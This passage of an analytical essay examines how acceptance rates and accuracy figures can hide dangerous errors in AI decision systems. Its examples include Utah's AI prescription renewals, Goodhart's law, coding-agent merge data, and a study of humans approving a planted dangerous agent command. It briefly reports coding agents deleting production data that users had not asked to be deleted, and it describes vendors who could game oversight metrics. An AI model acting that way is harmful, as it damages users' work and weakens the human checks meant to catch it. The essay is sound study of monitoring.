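# Why acceptance rates and average accuracy can mislead about the safety of AI decision systems

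## The two metrics and Goodhart's law

An AI decision system recommends or makes decisions about individual cases, such as whether to renew a prescription, grant a loan or block a payment. Organisations that run these systems often judge them by two numbers. The acceptance rate is the share of AI recommendations that the person responsible approves or follows. Average accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right, with each case counting equally. Both are easy to collect and to explain to a board, but both can exceed 95% while the system lets through most of the cases that seriously harm people.

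Utah's automated prescription renewals illustrate the problem because much of the argument about them has relied on figures of this kind. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has let Utah residents renew about 190 common medicines through an AI for $4 per renewal, under an agreement that waives certain state rules so the company can test the service. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in earlier data the AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99% of cases, which convinced the founders that the system could be safe and impressed the state's Department of Commerce. In April the state's medical licensing board demanded an immediate shutdown, but officials kept the programme running (Medical Economics, 2026). The state published five months of results in May, which TechTarget covered in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's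 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that those physicians worked for Doctronic.

The company has since claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) compares that claim with the data Doctronic gave the state. Of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed were flagged for safety, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

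None of this shows that the service hurt anyone, and it may be quite safe, but its agreement figure is weak evidence of safety. The figure counts a disagreement over the length of a refill the same as one over a drug that could kill the patient. Doctronic did sort its disagreements by severity, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that none posed more than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that no serious incidents were reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company did the sorting, and incidents are counted only if somebody notices and reports them. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, is more careful. It acknowledges that nobody can yet describe the real-world safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because nobody knows how the people who choose the service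 differ from other patients.

### Where in the workflow each number comes from

A decision workflow runs from input data through AI recommendation and human review to action and outcome. Neither metric measures anything at the input stage. In Utah, the input is the patient's answers and a dispensing record, which shows what pharmacies have already filled. According to the memorandum, a full health record might add recent kidney and liver tests, blood pressure over time, a new pregnancy, or a discharge note from a hospital that stopped the drug.

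The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a clinician. For the pilot's first 250 patients, physicians working for Doctronic check every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they check afterwards. The acceptance rate comes from this review. After that, the AI works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it, so most requests will have no acceptance rate because no clinician will review them. Doctronic describes its 97% figure as agreement. An agreement rate is a looser measure than an acceptance rate because it counts every case in which a person's judgement matches the AI's, whether or not the AI influenced that judgement.

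The action, such as a prescription at the pharmacy, follows review, and the outcome, whether the patient stays well, comes later. Accuracy should be measured at this later stage through outcome review, which means checking what happened after a decision, or what the right decision was, independently of whether anyone accepted it. But this requires a right answer for every case, and the cheapest way to get one is to ask a clinician for an opinion at the review stage. An organisation that does this is measuring agreement and calling it accuracy, so both metrics come from the same point in the workflow, before any harm occurs.

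This matters most when the reviewer and the AI lack the same information. A physician working from the same dispensing record as the AI can approve a renewal in good conscience and, like the AI, not know that the patient has a failing kidney. Researchers wrote in a medical journal article, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state's reply has some force. The state notes in its memorandum that a covering clinician working through a queue often approves ordinary renewals with no better information, and that the drug list leaves out medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. If the state is right, its argument supports the claim that automated renewal is about as safe as a hurried human one, but it doesn't make 97% agreement a measure of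 safety.

### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a renewal system handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 belong to the dangerous class, the usually rare cases in which a wrong decision does serious harm. The AI can either clear a request for renewal or flag it for a clinician. It flags 40 of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 safe ones.

| | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
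| Dangerous | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safe | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 139 | 9,861 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 40 of 139, or about 29%. The system makes 159 errors by clearing 60 dangerous cases and flagging 99 safe ones. It gets the other 9,841 cases right, so its average accuracy is 98.41%.

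A system that misses three in five dangerous requests can still have high average accuracy, because the measure counts a needless phone call from a clinician and a harmful prescription as equal mistakes. Comparing them properly requires weighting each kind of error by how serious it is.

The acceptance rate is no better at revealing dangerous errors. A reviewer who approves all 10,000 recommendations produces an acceptance rate of 100% and lets the 60 dangerous renewals through. A more diligent reviewer might overrule all 99 needless flags and approve the rest. The acceptance rate is then 99.01%, and the 99 documented corrections look like evidence that a human is paying attention, but the same 60 renewals still get through. They are also hard to find by reading, because only about one in 164 of the requests the AI clears is dangerous.

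### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people try to improve a number, which nobody in that example has done. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about monetary policy. He said that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it as a means of control. The social psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point at around the same time, arguably earlier. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

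The three versions differ in what goes wrong. In Goodhart's, a regularity can collapse without anyone cheating. In Strathern's, the measure stops being informative. Campbell's adds that the target damages the thing being measured. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar who confessed to more unsolved burglaries could get a lighter sentence because his confessions raised the rate. Campbell's version is the main concern for acceptance rates, because human review is itself a safeguard and a target for acceptance pressures the reviewer to stop objecting.

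*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart can happen without bad faith. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. A hospital that buys whichever of twenty AI products scored highest in a small trial should likewise expect the winner to do worse in use. If true quality varies between products with variance s², trial noise has variance n² and both follow a normal distribution, then a product's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by s²/(s² + n²). With equal variances,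 half of the winner's measured lead is expected to be luck. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat because the score can be corrected in this way, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These views are compatible because the hospital can discount the score, but the discount doesn't reveal which product is best.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so its readings stop tracking wind damage just as the damage becomes serious. Suppose that across clinics with acceptance rates between 80% and 95%, higher acceptance goes with better recommendations. A clinic at 99.9% may have reached that rate because its reviewers stopped reading the recommendations. The change can be abrupt, which makes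 it harder to anticipate than the gradual loss under regressional Goodhart.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against an automated scorer, gives answer length as a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scorer may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a lender might notice that loan officers accept recommendations that come with a clear written rationale, and so attach a fluent rationale to every recommendation, including weak ones. The acceptance rate would rise even though the underlying recommendations had not changed.

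*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with their own goals. The best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI vendor whose fee depends on the acceptance rate can steer difficult requests away from the system before anyone counts them. Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent who adapts to a metric without being paid to, and whose manoeuvre may bring no benefit until the regulator starts selecting on the metric. If this also happens in real deployments, a pilot in which nothing yet depends on the acceptance rate is poor evidence of how the rate will behave once a contract depends on it.

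In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal. Long tails, in which very large discrepancies occasionally occur, favour the harmful case. Their setting is abstract, and nobody has fitted it to prescription renewals. The long-tail condition is still a concern for a system with a small dangerous class, where most gaps between "accepted" and "right" are trivial but a few are enormous.

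### Misreading a metric and ruining one

A metric can mislead because people misread it or because they game it, and these failures have different remedies. Goodhart's law covers only gaming. The 98.41% figure in the example is correct, nobody gamed it, and it would be the same if no one's pay depended on it. It misleads only readers who take it as a measure of how many dangerous requests get through. Printing the 40% recall beside it would fix most of that. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends using several metrics instead of one, together with outside audits and qualitative accounts. Using several metrics works well against misreading.

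A metric is less reliable when people have a reason to raise it. A manager rewarded for recall can reach 100% by flagging all 10,000 requests. The trick would show in precision, which would fall to 1%. But if the manager also decides which requests count as dangerous, no combination of precision and recall will reveal the manipulation.

A misread metric was a poor guide to harm from the start, whereas a degraded one was a decent guide until someone attached a reward to it. An organisation can tell these failures apart only by comparing the metric with independently reviewed outcomes over time. Nothing in the public record points to gaming in Utah, so the problem with the 97% figure looks like misreading. However, Doctronic plans to expand to other states, which gives it a reason to want the number high.

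People subject to a system's decisions can also degrade its accuracy. Nearly fifty years after his original paper, Goodhart co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. Future applicants then adjust their inputs to get a better score. Suppose the score rises by β for each unit of some input, and shifting that input by an amount a costs the applicant ca²/2. The gain βa minus the cost is largest at a = β/c, so the score rises by β²/c even though the applicant's real situation hasn't changed. With β = 2 and c = 4, the applicant shifts the input by half a unit and gains a full point.

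If the statistician knows how hard it is for applicants to manipulate their scores, they can simply subtract the expected inflation from everyone's score. This makes the predictions accurate again, but applicants keep manipulating because anyone who stopped would be at a disadvantage. Operators seldom know the difficulty of manipulation that well. Utah's memorandum proposes that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bruising and bleeding before each refill. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also gives patients who want the refill in a minute a reason to answer "no" even when that is untrue. Accuracy measured on honest answers would then overstate accuracy in use.

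### Measurements that look normal during a failure

A metric can also stay flat while the system gets worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement evaluation-blind to a class of failures if its value during such a failure is indistinguishable from its value in normal operation and no other signal reveals the difference. One of the paper's cases is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was hardly AI but illustrates the same problem. Auditors treated its output as the truth about branch accounts, so the audits found nothing wrong with the software, and its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

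Suppose, in the example of 10,000 requests, that a software update halves recall. The AI now flags 20 of the 100 dangerous requests and clears 80, so 20 more dangerous prescriptions go out than before. Errors rise from 159 to 179, and accuracy falls from 98.41% to 98.21%. Chance alone moves an accuracy figure over 10,000 requests by about an eighth of a percentage point (one standard deviation), so a manager who saw the drop on a monthly chart would probably attribute it to chance.

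Bajaj calls the blindness incidental when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it, and structural when no use of the available signals could reveal the failure. The halved recall is incidental, provided someone can find out which requests were dangerous. If a renewal is dangerous because of a blood test result that nobody in the workflow has obtained, the blindness is structural, and a better dashboard won't help until someone adds the result to the workflow.

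The concept of silent failure is more useful than the statistics that accompany it. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 19 of them, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The percentage excludes 14 synthetic composites that she added. She assigned the labels herself, and a second engineer who checked 20 incidents agreed with her choice of failure class on all of them. Five of the 19 are failures of the evaluation machinery itself, a class that is silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also draws heavily on court records and regulatory filings, which over-represent severe cases. It cannot include silent failures that nobody has discovered, so it is a poor basis for estimating how common silent failures are.

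## What an acceptance rate can and cannot show

An acceptance rate counts all the recommendations that people approve, both right and wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation is a failure of review, but it raises the rate by as much as correctly approving a right one.

Let *a* be the AI's average accuracy, so that a share 1 − *a* of its recommendations are wrong. Let *s* be the share of right recommendations that reviewers accept, and *e* the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Right, accepted recommendations make up *a·s* of the total, and wrong, accepted ones make up (1 − *a*)·*e*. The acceptance rate *A* is the sum:

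*A = a·s + (1 − a)·e*

In the example of 10,000 renewal requests, *a* is 0.9841. Suppose reviewers accept 97.5% of the right recommendations and reject the other 2.5% out of caution or habit. The right recommendations then contribute just under 95.95 percentage points to *A*, and the rest of *A* depends on how many of the AI's errors the reviewers catch.

| Share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch | *e* | Acceptance rate |
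|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 95.9% |
| 13.6% | 0.864 | 97.3% |
| None | 1 | 97.5% |

With *a* and *s* fixed, vigilance can change the acceptance rate by at most the AI's error rate, here 1.59 points. A reviewer who catches every error has a rate that much lower than one who catches none. This range shrinks as the AI improves, so the acceptance rate is least informative about human checking in the most accurate systems.

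The acceptance rate gives a reliable estimate of *e* only if *s* is known very precisely. Rearranging the formula gives *e* = (*A* − *a·s*)/(1 − *a*), and dividing by 1 − *a*, which is 0.0159 here, turns a one-point error in *s* into a 62-point error in *e*. Suppose reviewers accept 96.5% of right recommendations and every wrong one. A manager who believed that *s* was 97.5% would calculate that reviewers catch 62% of errors, when they catch none. Measuring *s* requires knowing which recommendations were right, and that takes outcome review.

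Like average accuracy, the formula counts all errors equally. A reviewer who stops all 60 dangerous renewals but lets the 99 needless flags stand has an acceptance rate of 96.9%. One who overturns all the needless flags but lets the dangerous renewals through has a rate of 96.5%, and so looks slightly more independent of the machine.

### What organisations count as acceptance

The formula is valid only if acceptance is recorded correctly. In practice, a system may count a click, a lack of response, an unchanged default, an edited draft or a merge as acceptance, and the choice among these can affect the acceptance rate more than the reviewers' decisions do.

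Coding assistants, which suggest lines of code as a programmer types, usually record acceptance as a click. LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025) describes the metric as how often a developer implements a suggestion. A click still counts if the developer deletes the code ten minutes later, so the rate tends to overstate how much of the AI's work survives. It can also understate the tool's usefulness, because a developer may reject a suggestion and still take an idea from it.

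A doctor's silence is harder to interpret. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied a Korean emergency department whose prescribing software shows warnings that need no response. If the doctor ignores a warning, the original order stands, so silence counts as a refusal. In a system whose recommendations take effect unless someone objects, silence would count as acceptance. A doctor who never looked at the screen would therefore have an acceptance rate of 0% in the first system and 100% in the second.

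An alert recorded as followed may still have been overridden. The department's logs listed 182 of the alerts in the study as followed. When Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had dropped the order and then placed it again. They counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, and their totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

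When a system sets a default, its acceptance rate can include users who never noticed the default. The American prescribing system studied in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) warned about drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function and also changed the default dose or frequency on the order form. A prescriber who leaves such a default alone may have weighed it carefully or may not have noticed it, and a log of final orders looks the same either way.

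When people edit a draft before using it, the organisation has to decide how much editing still counts as acceptance. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source software project, to look again at 47 human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. The maintainers would have accepted 68% as they stood, but rated around 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Counting "accepted with small edits" as acceptance could therefore raise the rate by about 17 percentage points without any change in the work. Google avoids the all-or-nothing choice by recording the origin of individual bytes as programmers write. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, used those records to estimate how much AI-written text remained in each finished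 change.

A project merges a proposed change, known as a pull request, when it adopts the change into its shared code. This need not involve much reading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which 61.4% of pull requests from AI coding agents had no recorded human review. It also cites a study of rejected requests that found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of cases. Projects sometimes reject good code, for instance because someone else has already fixed the problem. A merge rate can therefore overstate how much checking took place and understate how often the AI was right.

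### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, interactions and doses for decades, and researchers have often compared the doctors' responses with other clinicians' later judgements. Most of this software follows fixed rules and is much simpler than current AI, but it too recommends changes that a person follows or overrides. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that the person doesn't override.

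*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across them, prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers later judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are too wide to be much use, and they are wide partly because the hospitals and criteria differed. A comparison within one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues in outpatient clinics, is more informative.

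| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Prescribers accepted about 22% of the allergy alerts and about the same share of the kidney alerts, but their overrides were nearly always right for allergy alerts and nearly always wrong for kidney alerts. A hospital watching only the acceptance rate would have had no reason to treat the two differently, although it should probably have switched off many of the allergy alerts and worried about the kidney ones.

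Cho and colleagues examined kidney alerts in more detail. Over three years, 584 outpatient prescribers received 4,120 of these alerts and overrode 3,221, or 78.2%. The researchers sampled 300 overrides from prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts each, taking 200 from the 25 most frequent overriders and 100 from the rest. Six clinicians set criteria for an appropriate override, based on the trend in the patient's kidney function, the medical notes and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute. One researcher extracted the evidence from each record, a physician reviewed it, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know any prescriber's override rate. After exclusions, 289 cases remained, and the reviewers judged 85 of them, or 29.4%, appropriate.

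The study did not review the alerts that prescribers accepted, so it does not give *s* or *e* directly, but its results do put an upper limit on *s*. If the 289 cases are typical of all the overrides, right alerts that prescribers overrode made up about 55% of all alerts (78.2% × 70.6%). Even if all of the 21.8% that prescribers accepted were right, they followed only about 28% of the right alerts. Treating the 289 cases as typical is a strong assumption, because only 40 of the 584 prescribers had received enough alerts to qualify for the sample.

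Individual override rates were a poor guide to judgement. The frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others in the sample dismissed 78.9%, but the share of overrides that were appropriate was 28.4% in the first group and 31.6% in the second. A manager who singled out the frequent overriders would have found people whose overrides were about as likely to be appropriate as those of the others.

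In the Korean emergency department, low acceptance was mostly a sign that the alerts were bad. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Their sample covered 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so it probably makes the software look worse than it was. The reviewers agreed only weakly about the doctors' responses, with a kappa of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparable figure in the American study was 0.93.

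Later judgements of whether an override was appropriate can be unreliable. Nanji's team and Cho's had members in common and studied outpatient prescribing over the same three years, yet they judged 12% and 29.4% of kidney overrides appropriate. Differences in sampling and strictness probably explain much of that gap. There is still some evidence that such judgements are related to harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study in which there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. If the reviewers knew what had happened to the patients, hindsight could explain some of this sixfold difference, but probably not all of it.

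### Accepted code and felt speed

Software companies adopted the acceptance rate because it seemed to track whether programmers found coding assistants helpful, which was mainly what the companies wanted to know at the time. In 2022 Albert Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub compared survey answers from users of Copilot, the company's coding assistant, with records of how they used it. The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive developers felt than measures of how long the accepted code lasted. But the finding concerned perceived productivity, and later work showed how much that can differ from the time tasks actually take.

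METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up. The trial did not test whether people who accepted more suggestions worked faster, so it bears only indirectly on the acceptance rate. But if acceptance predicts whether developers feel that a tool helps, and they can be wrong about that, then acceptance is poor evidence that the tool helps.

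The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026.

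Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that effect. Its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. The current tools may well deliver large gains, but neither the survey nor a count of accepted suggestions is a good way to measure them.

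Two acceptance tests can also give different results for the same code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems on which an automated grader accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the grader's. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some solutions for style, but others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

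The adjustment was necessary because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes on a second review, although all of them had been accepted before. Some of the rejections came from the set-up, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and were looking at old problems. The result still suggests that acceptance depends a good deal on who reviews a change and when. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and none of the AIs had a chance to respond to criticism, so the results are a poor measure of what coding agents can do now. The warning against assuming that a change is usable because it passed a test applies to any model.

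### Changes after the merge

By 2026, enough AI-written code was in use for researchers to track what happened to it after it was accepted. Merging a change means accepting it, so any merged change that later needs repair or removal may have been wrongly accepted.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked merged pull requests for 30 days to see whether a later change repaired them. An automated filter picked out bug fixes that touched the same files. Two of the researchers then classified a sample of the pairs, and a language model classified the rest. A researcher rechecked cases that the model had labelled as direct fixes and confirmed 90% of them. Of the 2,012 merged changes by AI agents, 74 (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, with a confidence interval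 from 1.10 to 2.39.

These percentages are a rough lower bound on how often defective changes were accepted. They leave out defects that nobody noticed within a month and defects that somebody repaired without touching the same files. The agents' figure would have been 20.9% using the filter alone, without checking whether the later change repaired the earlier one.

Tracking only whether accepted code stays in place can miss differences in how often it is later corrected. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Later changes replaced or removed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates, and the 11% difference was well within chance. But developers and agents corrected AI-written lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0%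 of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

Xia and Miller also found that for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate at which later changes replaced AI-written lines, relative to human-written ones, was about 6% higher. This is a correlation across projects, and a project that skips reviews may be careless in other ways too. Still, we would expect this pattern if a merge is weaker evidence of code quality when nobody has read the code.

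Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed about 854,000 lines from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways. In their analysis, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, was changed sooner than human code. Only three showed this once the calculation allowed for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, the result about corrections depended on how they separated bug fixes from other later changes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of 0.38, while language models reached about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules backed up by a language model, and they report a kappa of 0.94 on 100 changes that one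 of them labelled by hand. Takerngsaksiri's study found an excess of fixes using a different method, which makes a real difference in defects more plausible, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

Inside large companies, the most visible failures have not increased. At Google, Tran and colleagues studied 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026, and looked closely at those in the programming language C++. After adoption, engineers reverted (undid) AI-written C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Before adoption, the AI-written changes had about 1.3 times as many build failures and nearly twice as many review comments that the programmer had to resolve. The low revert rate may therefore be due in large part to the reviewers. Even after review, computing costs grew about 5% more over the year for functions written mostly by AI than for those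 written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. Tran and colleagues conclude that acceptance of the tool's suggestions is not enough on its own to measure quality.

Human review can also become less thorough without any immediate effect on reverts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer and nearly did so after ten months. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. There may also be harms that take longer to appear, like those at Google,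 which a count of reverts would miss. The company measured success by the number of merged changes, which doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

Meta reports outcomes alongside approvals, which is better practice. Its automated reviewer, *RADAR*, approves changes that a risk score marks as safe enough. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the approval rate reached 60.31% after the company raised the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk. The rate therefore reflects company policy as much as the quality of the code. Changes that went through RADAR were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These rates should be lower anyway, because RADAR handles changes that the company already considers low-risk. They are good evidence that the risk score works, but much weaker evidence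 that automated review is as safe as human review.

### When the rate is useful

The acceptance rate has advantages. Software records it automatically, and it is available on the first day, while fixes, reverts and injured patients take weeks or months to show up. Sabrina Farmer, GitLab's chief technology officer, told LeadDev that it also gives companies a common basis for comparing tools. DX's *AI acceptance rate*, a blog post by a company that sells developer-productivity measurement, compares the metric to counting lines of code but says it has a role in evaluating a new tool. If hardly anyone accepts a tool's suggestions, something is probably wrong with them.

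Some evidence supports using acceptance rates to compare products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) collected 37,623 pull requests by five AI coding agents and by human programmers, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The merge rates below come from its counts and match those for the same five agents in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026).

| Author of the change | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted |
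|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Human programmers | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% |

The AI agent with the highest merge rate had the lowest revert rate, and the two with the lowest merge rates had the highest revert rates, so acceptance seems to have been some indication of quality here. But there are only five agents, they did not work on the same tasks, and the revert rates of three of them are statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan detected reverts by searching the history of one file per change for messages that indicated a revert. This method misses rewrites without such a message and may count reverts of unrelated work. The table would justify trying the 2025 version of Codex before that of Copilot, but it supports little else.

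The acceptance rate is most useful when it falls suddenly. In the renewal example, if reviewers accept 97.5% of right recommendations, the formula gives a rate of at least 95.9%, however many errors they catch. Better error-catching therefore cannot explain a drop to 90%. Either the AI has become less accurate or reviewers have started to refuse right recommendations. Reviewers may change their habits gradually, but a faulty software update or a broken data feed can take effect overnight, so a sharp drop is a good reason to check the system first.

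A steady rate is much less reassuring. For fixed *s* and *e*, each point of lost accuracy lowers the acceptance rate by *s* − *e* points, so the size of the drop depends on how well reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls by ten points, from 98.41% to 88.41%. If reviewers catch every error, the acceptance rate falls by 9.75 points, which somebody will surely notice. If they catch 13.6% of errors, it falls by 1.1 points, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation. If they catch none, the rate rises by 0.25 points, because there are fewer right recommendations for them to refuse and they still accept all the wrong ones.

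Refused recommendations are also worth reading individually, because a reviewer has already doubted them. With the original accuracy and a 13.6% catch rate, reviewers of the 10,000 renewals would refuse about 268 recommendations, and about 22 of those would be real errors. Reading all 268 would take a clinician a few days at most and might reveal a pattern worth fixing. The other 137 errors would be among the 9,732 recommendations the reviewers accepted.

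## Why human reviewers accept wrong recommendations

The 13.6% catch rate in the renewal example is a real figure from programming, not medicine. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) includes data on how people supervise the AI company's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve or refuse a command before running it. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the work plans the agent presents for approval.

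Neither figure measures how many errors people catch. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap between the figures suggests that people are willing to reject the agent's proposals when it gives them something substantial to read.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

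Anthropic also ran the 1,053 commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed the other 116, and the testers refused only six of those (about 5%). Combining the two checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because auto mode also blocked nearly all the commands that the testers refused.

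These results have important limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not harm their own work. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic was also justifying its switch to auto mode as the default, and poor results for manual review helped its case.

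Anthropic's data from real work supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety software had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

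### Automation bias

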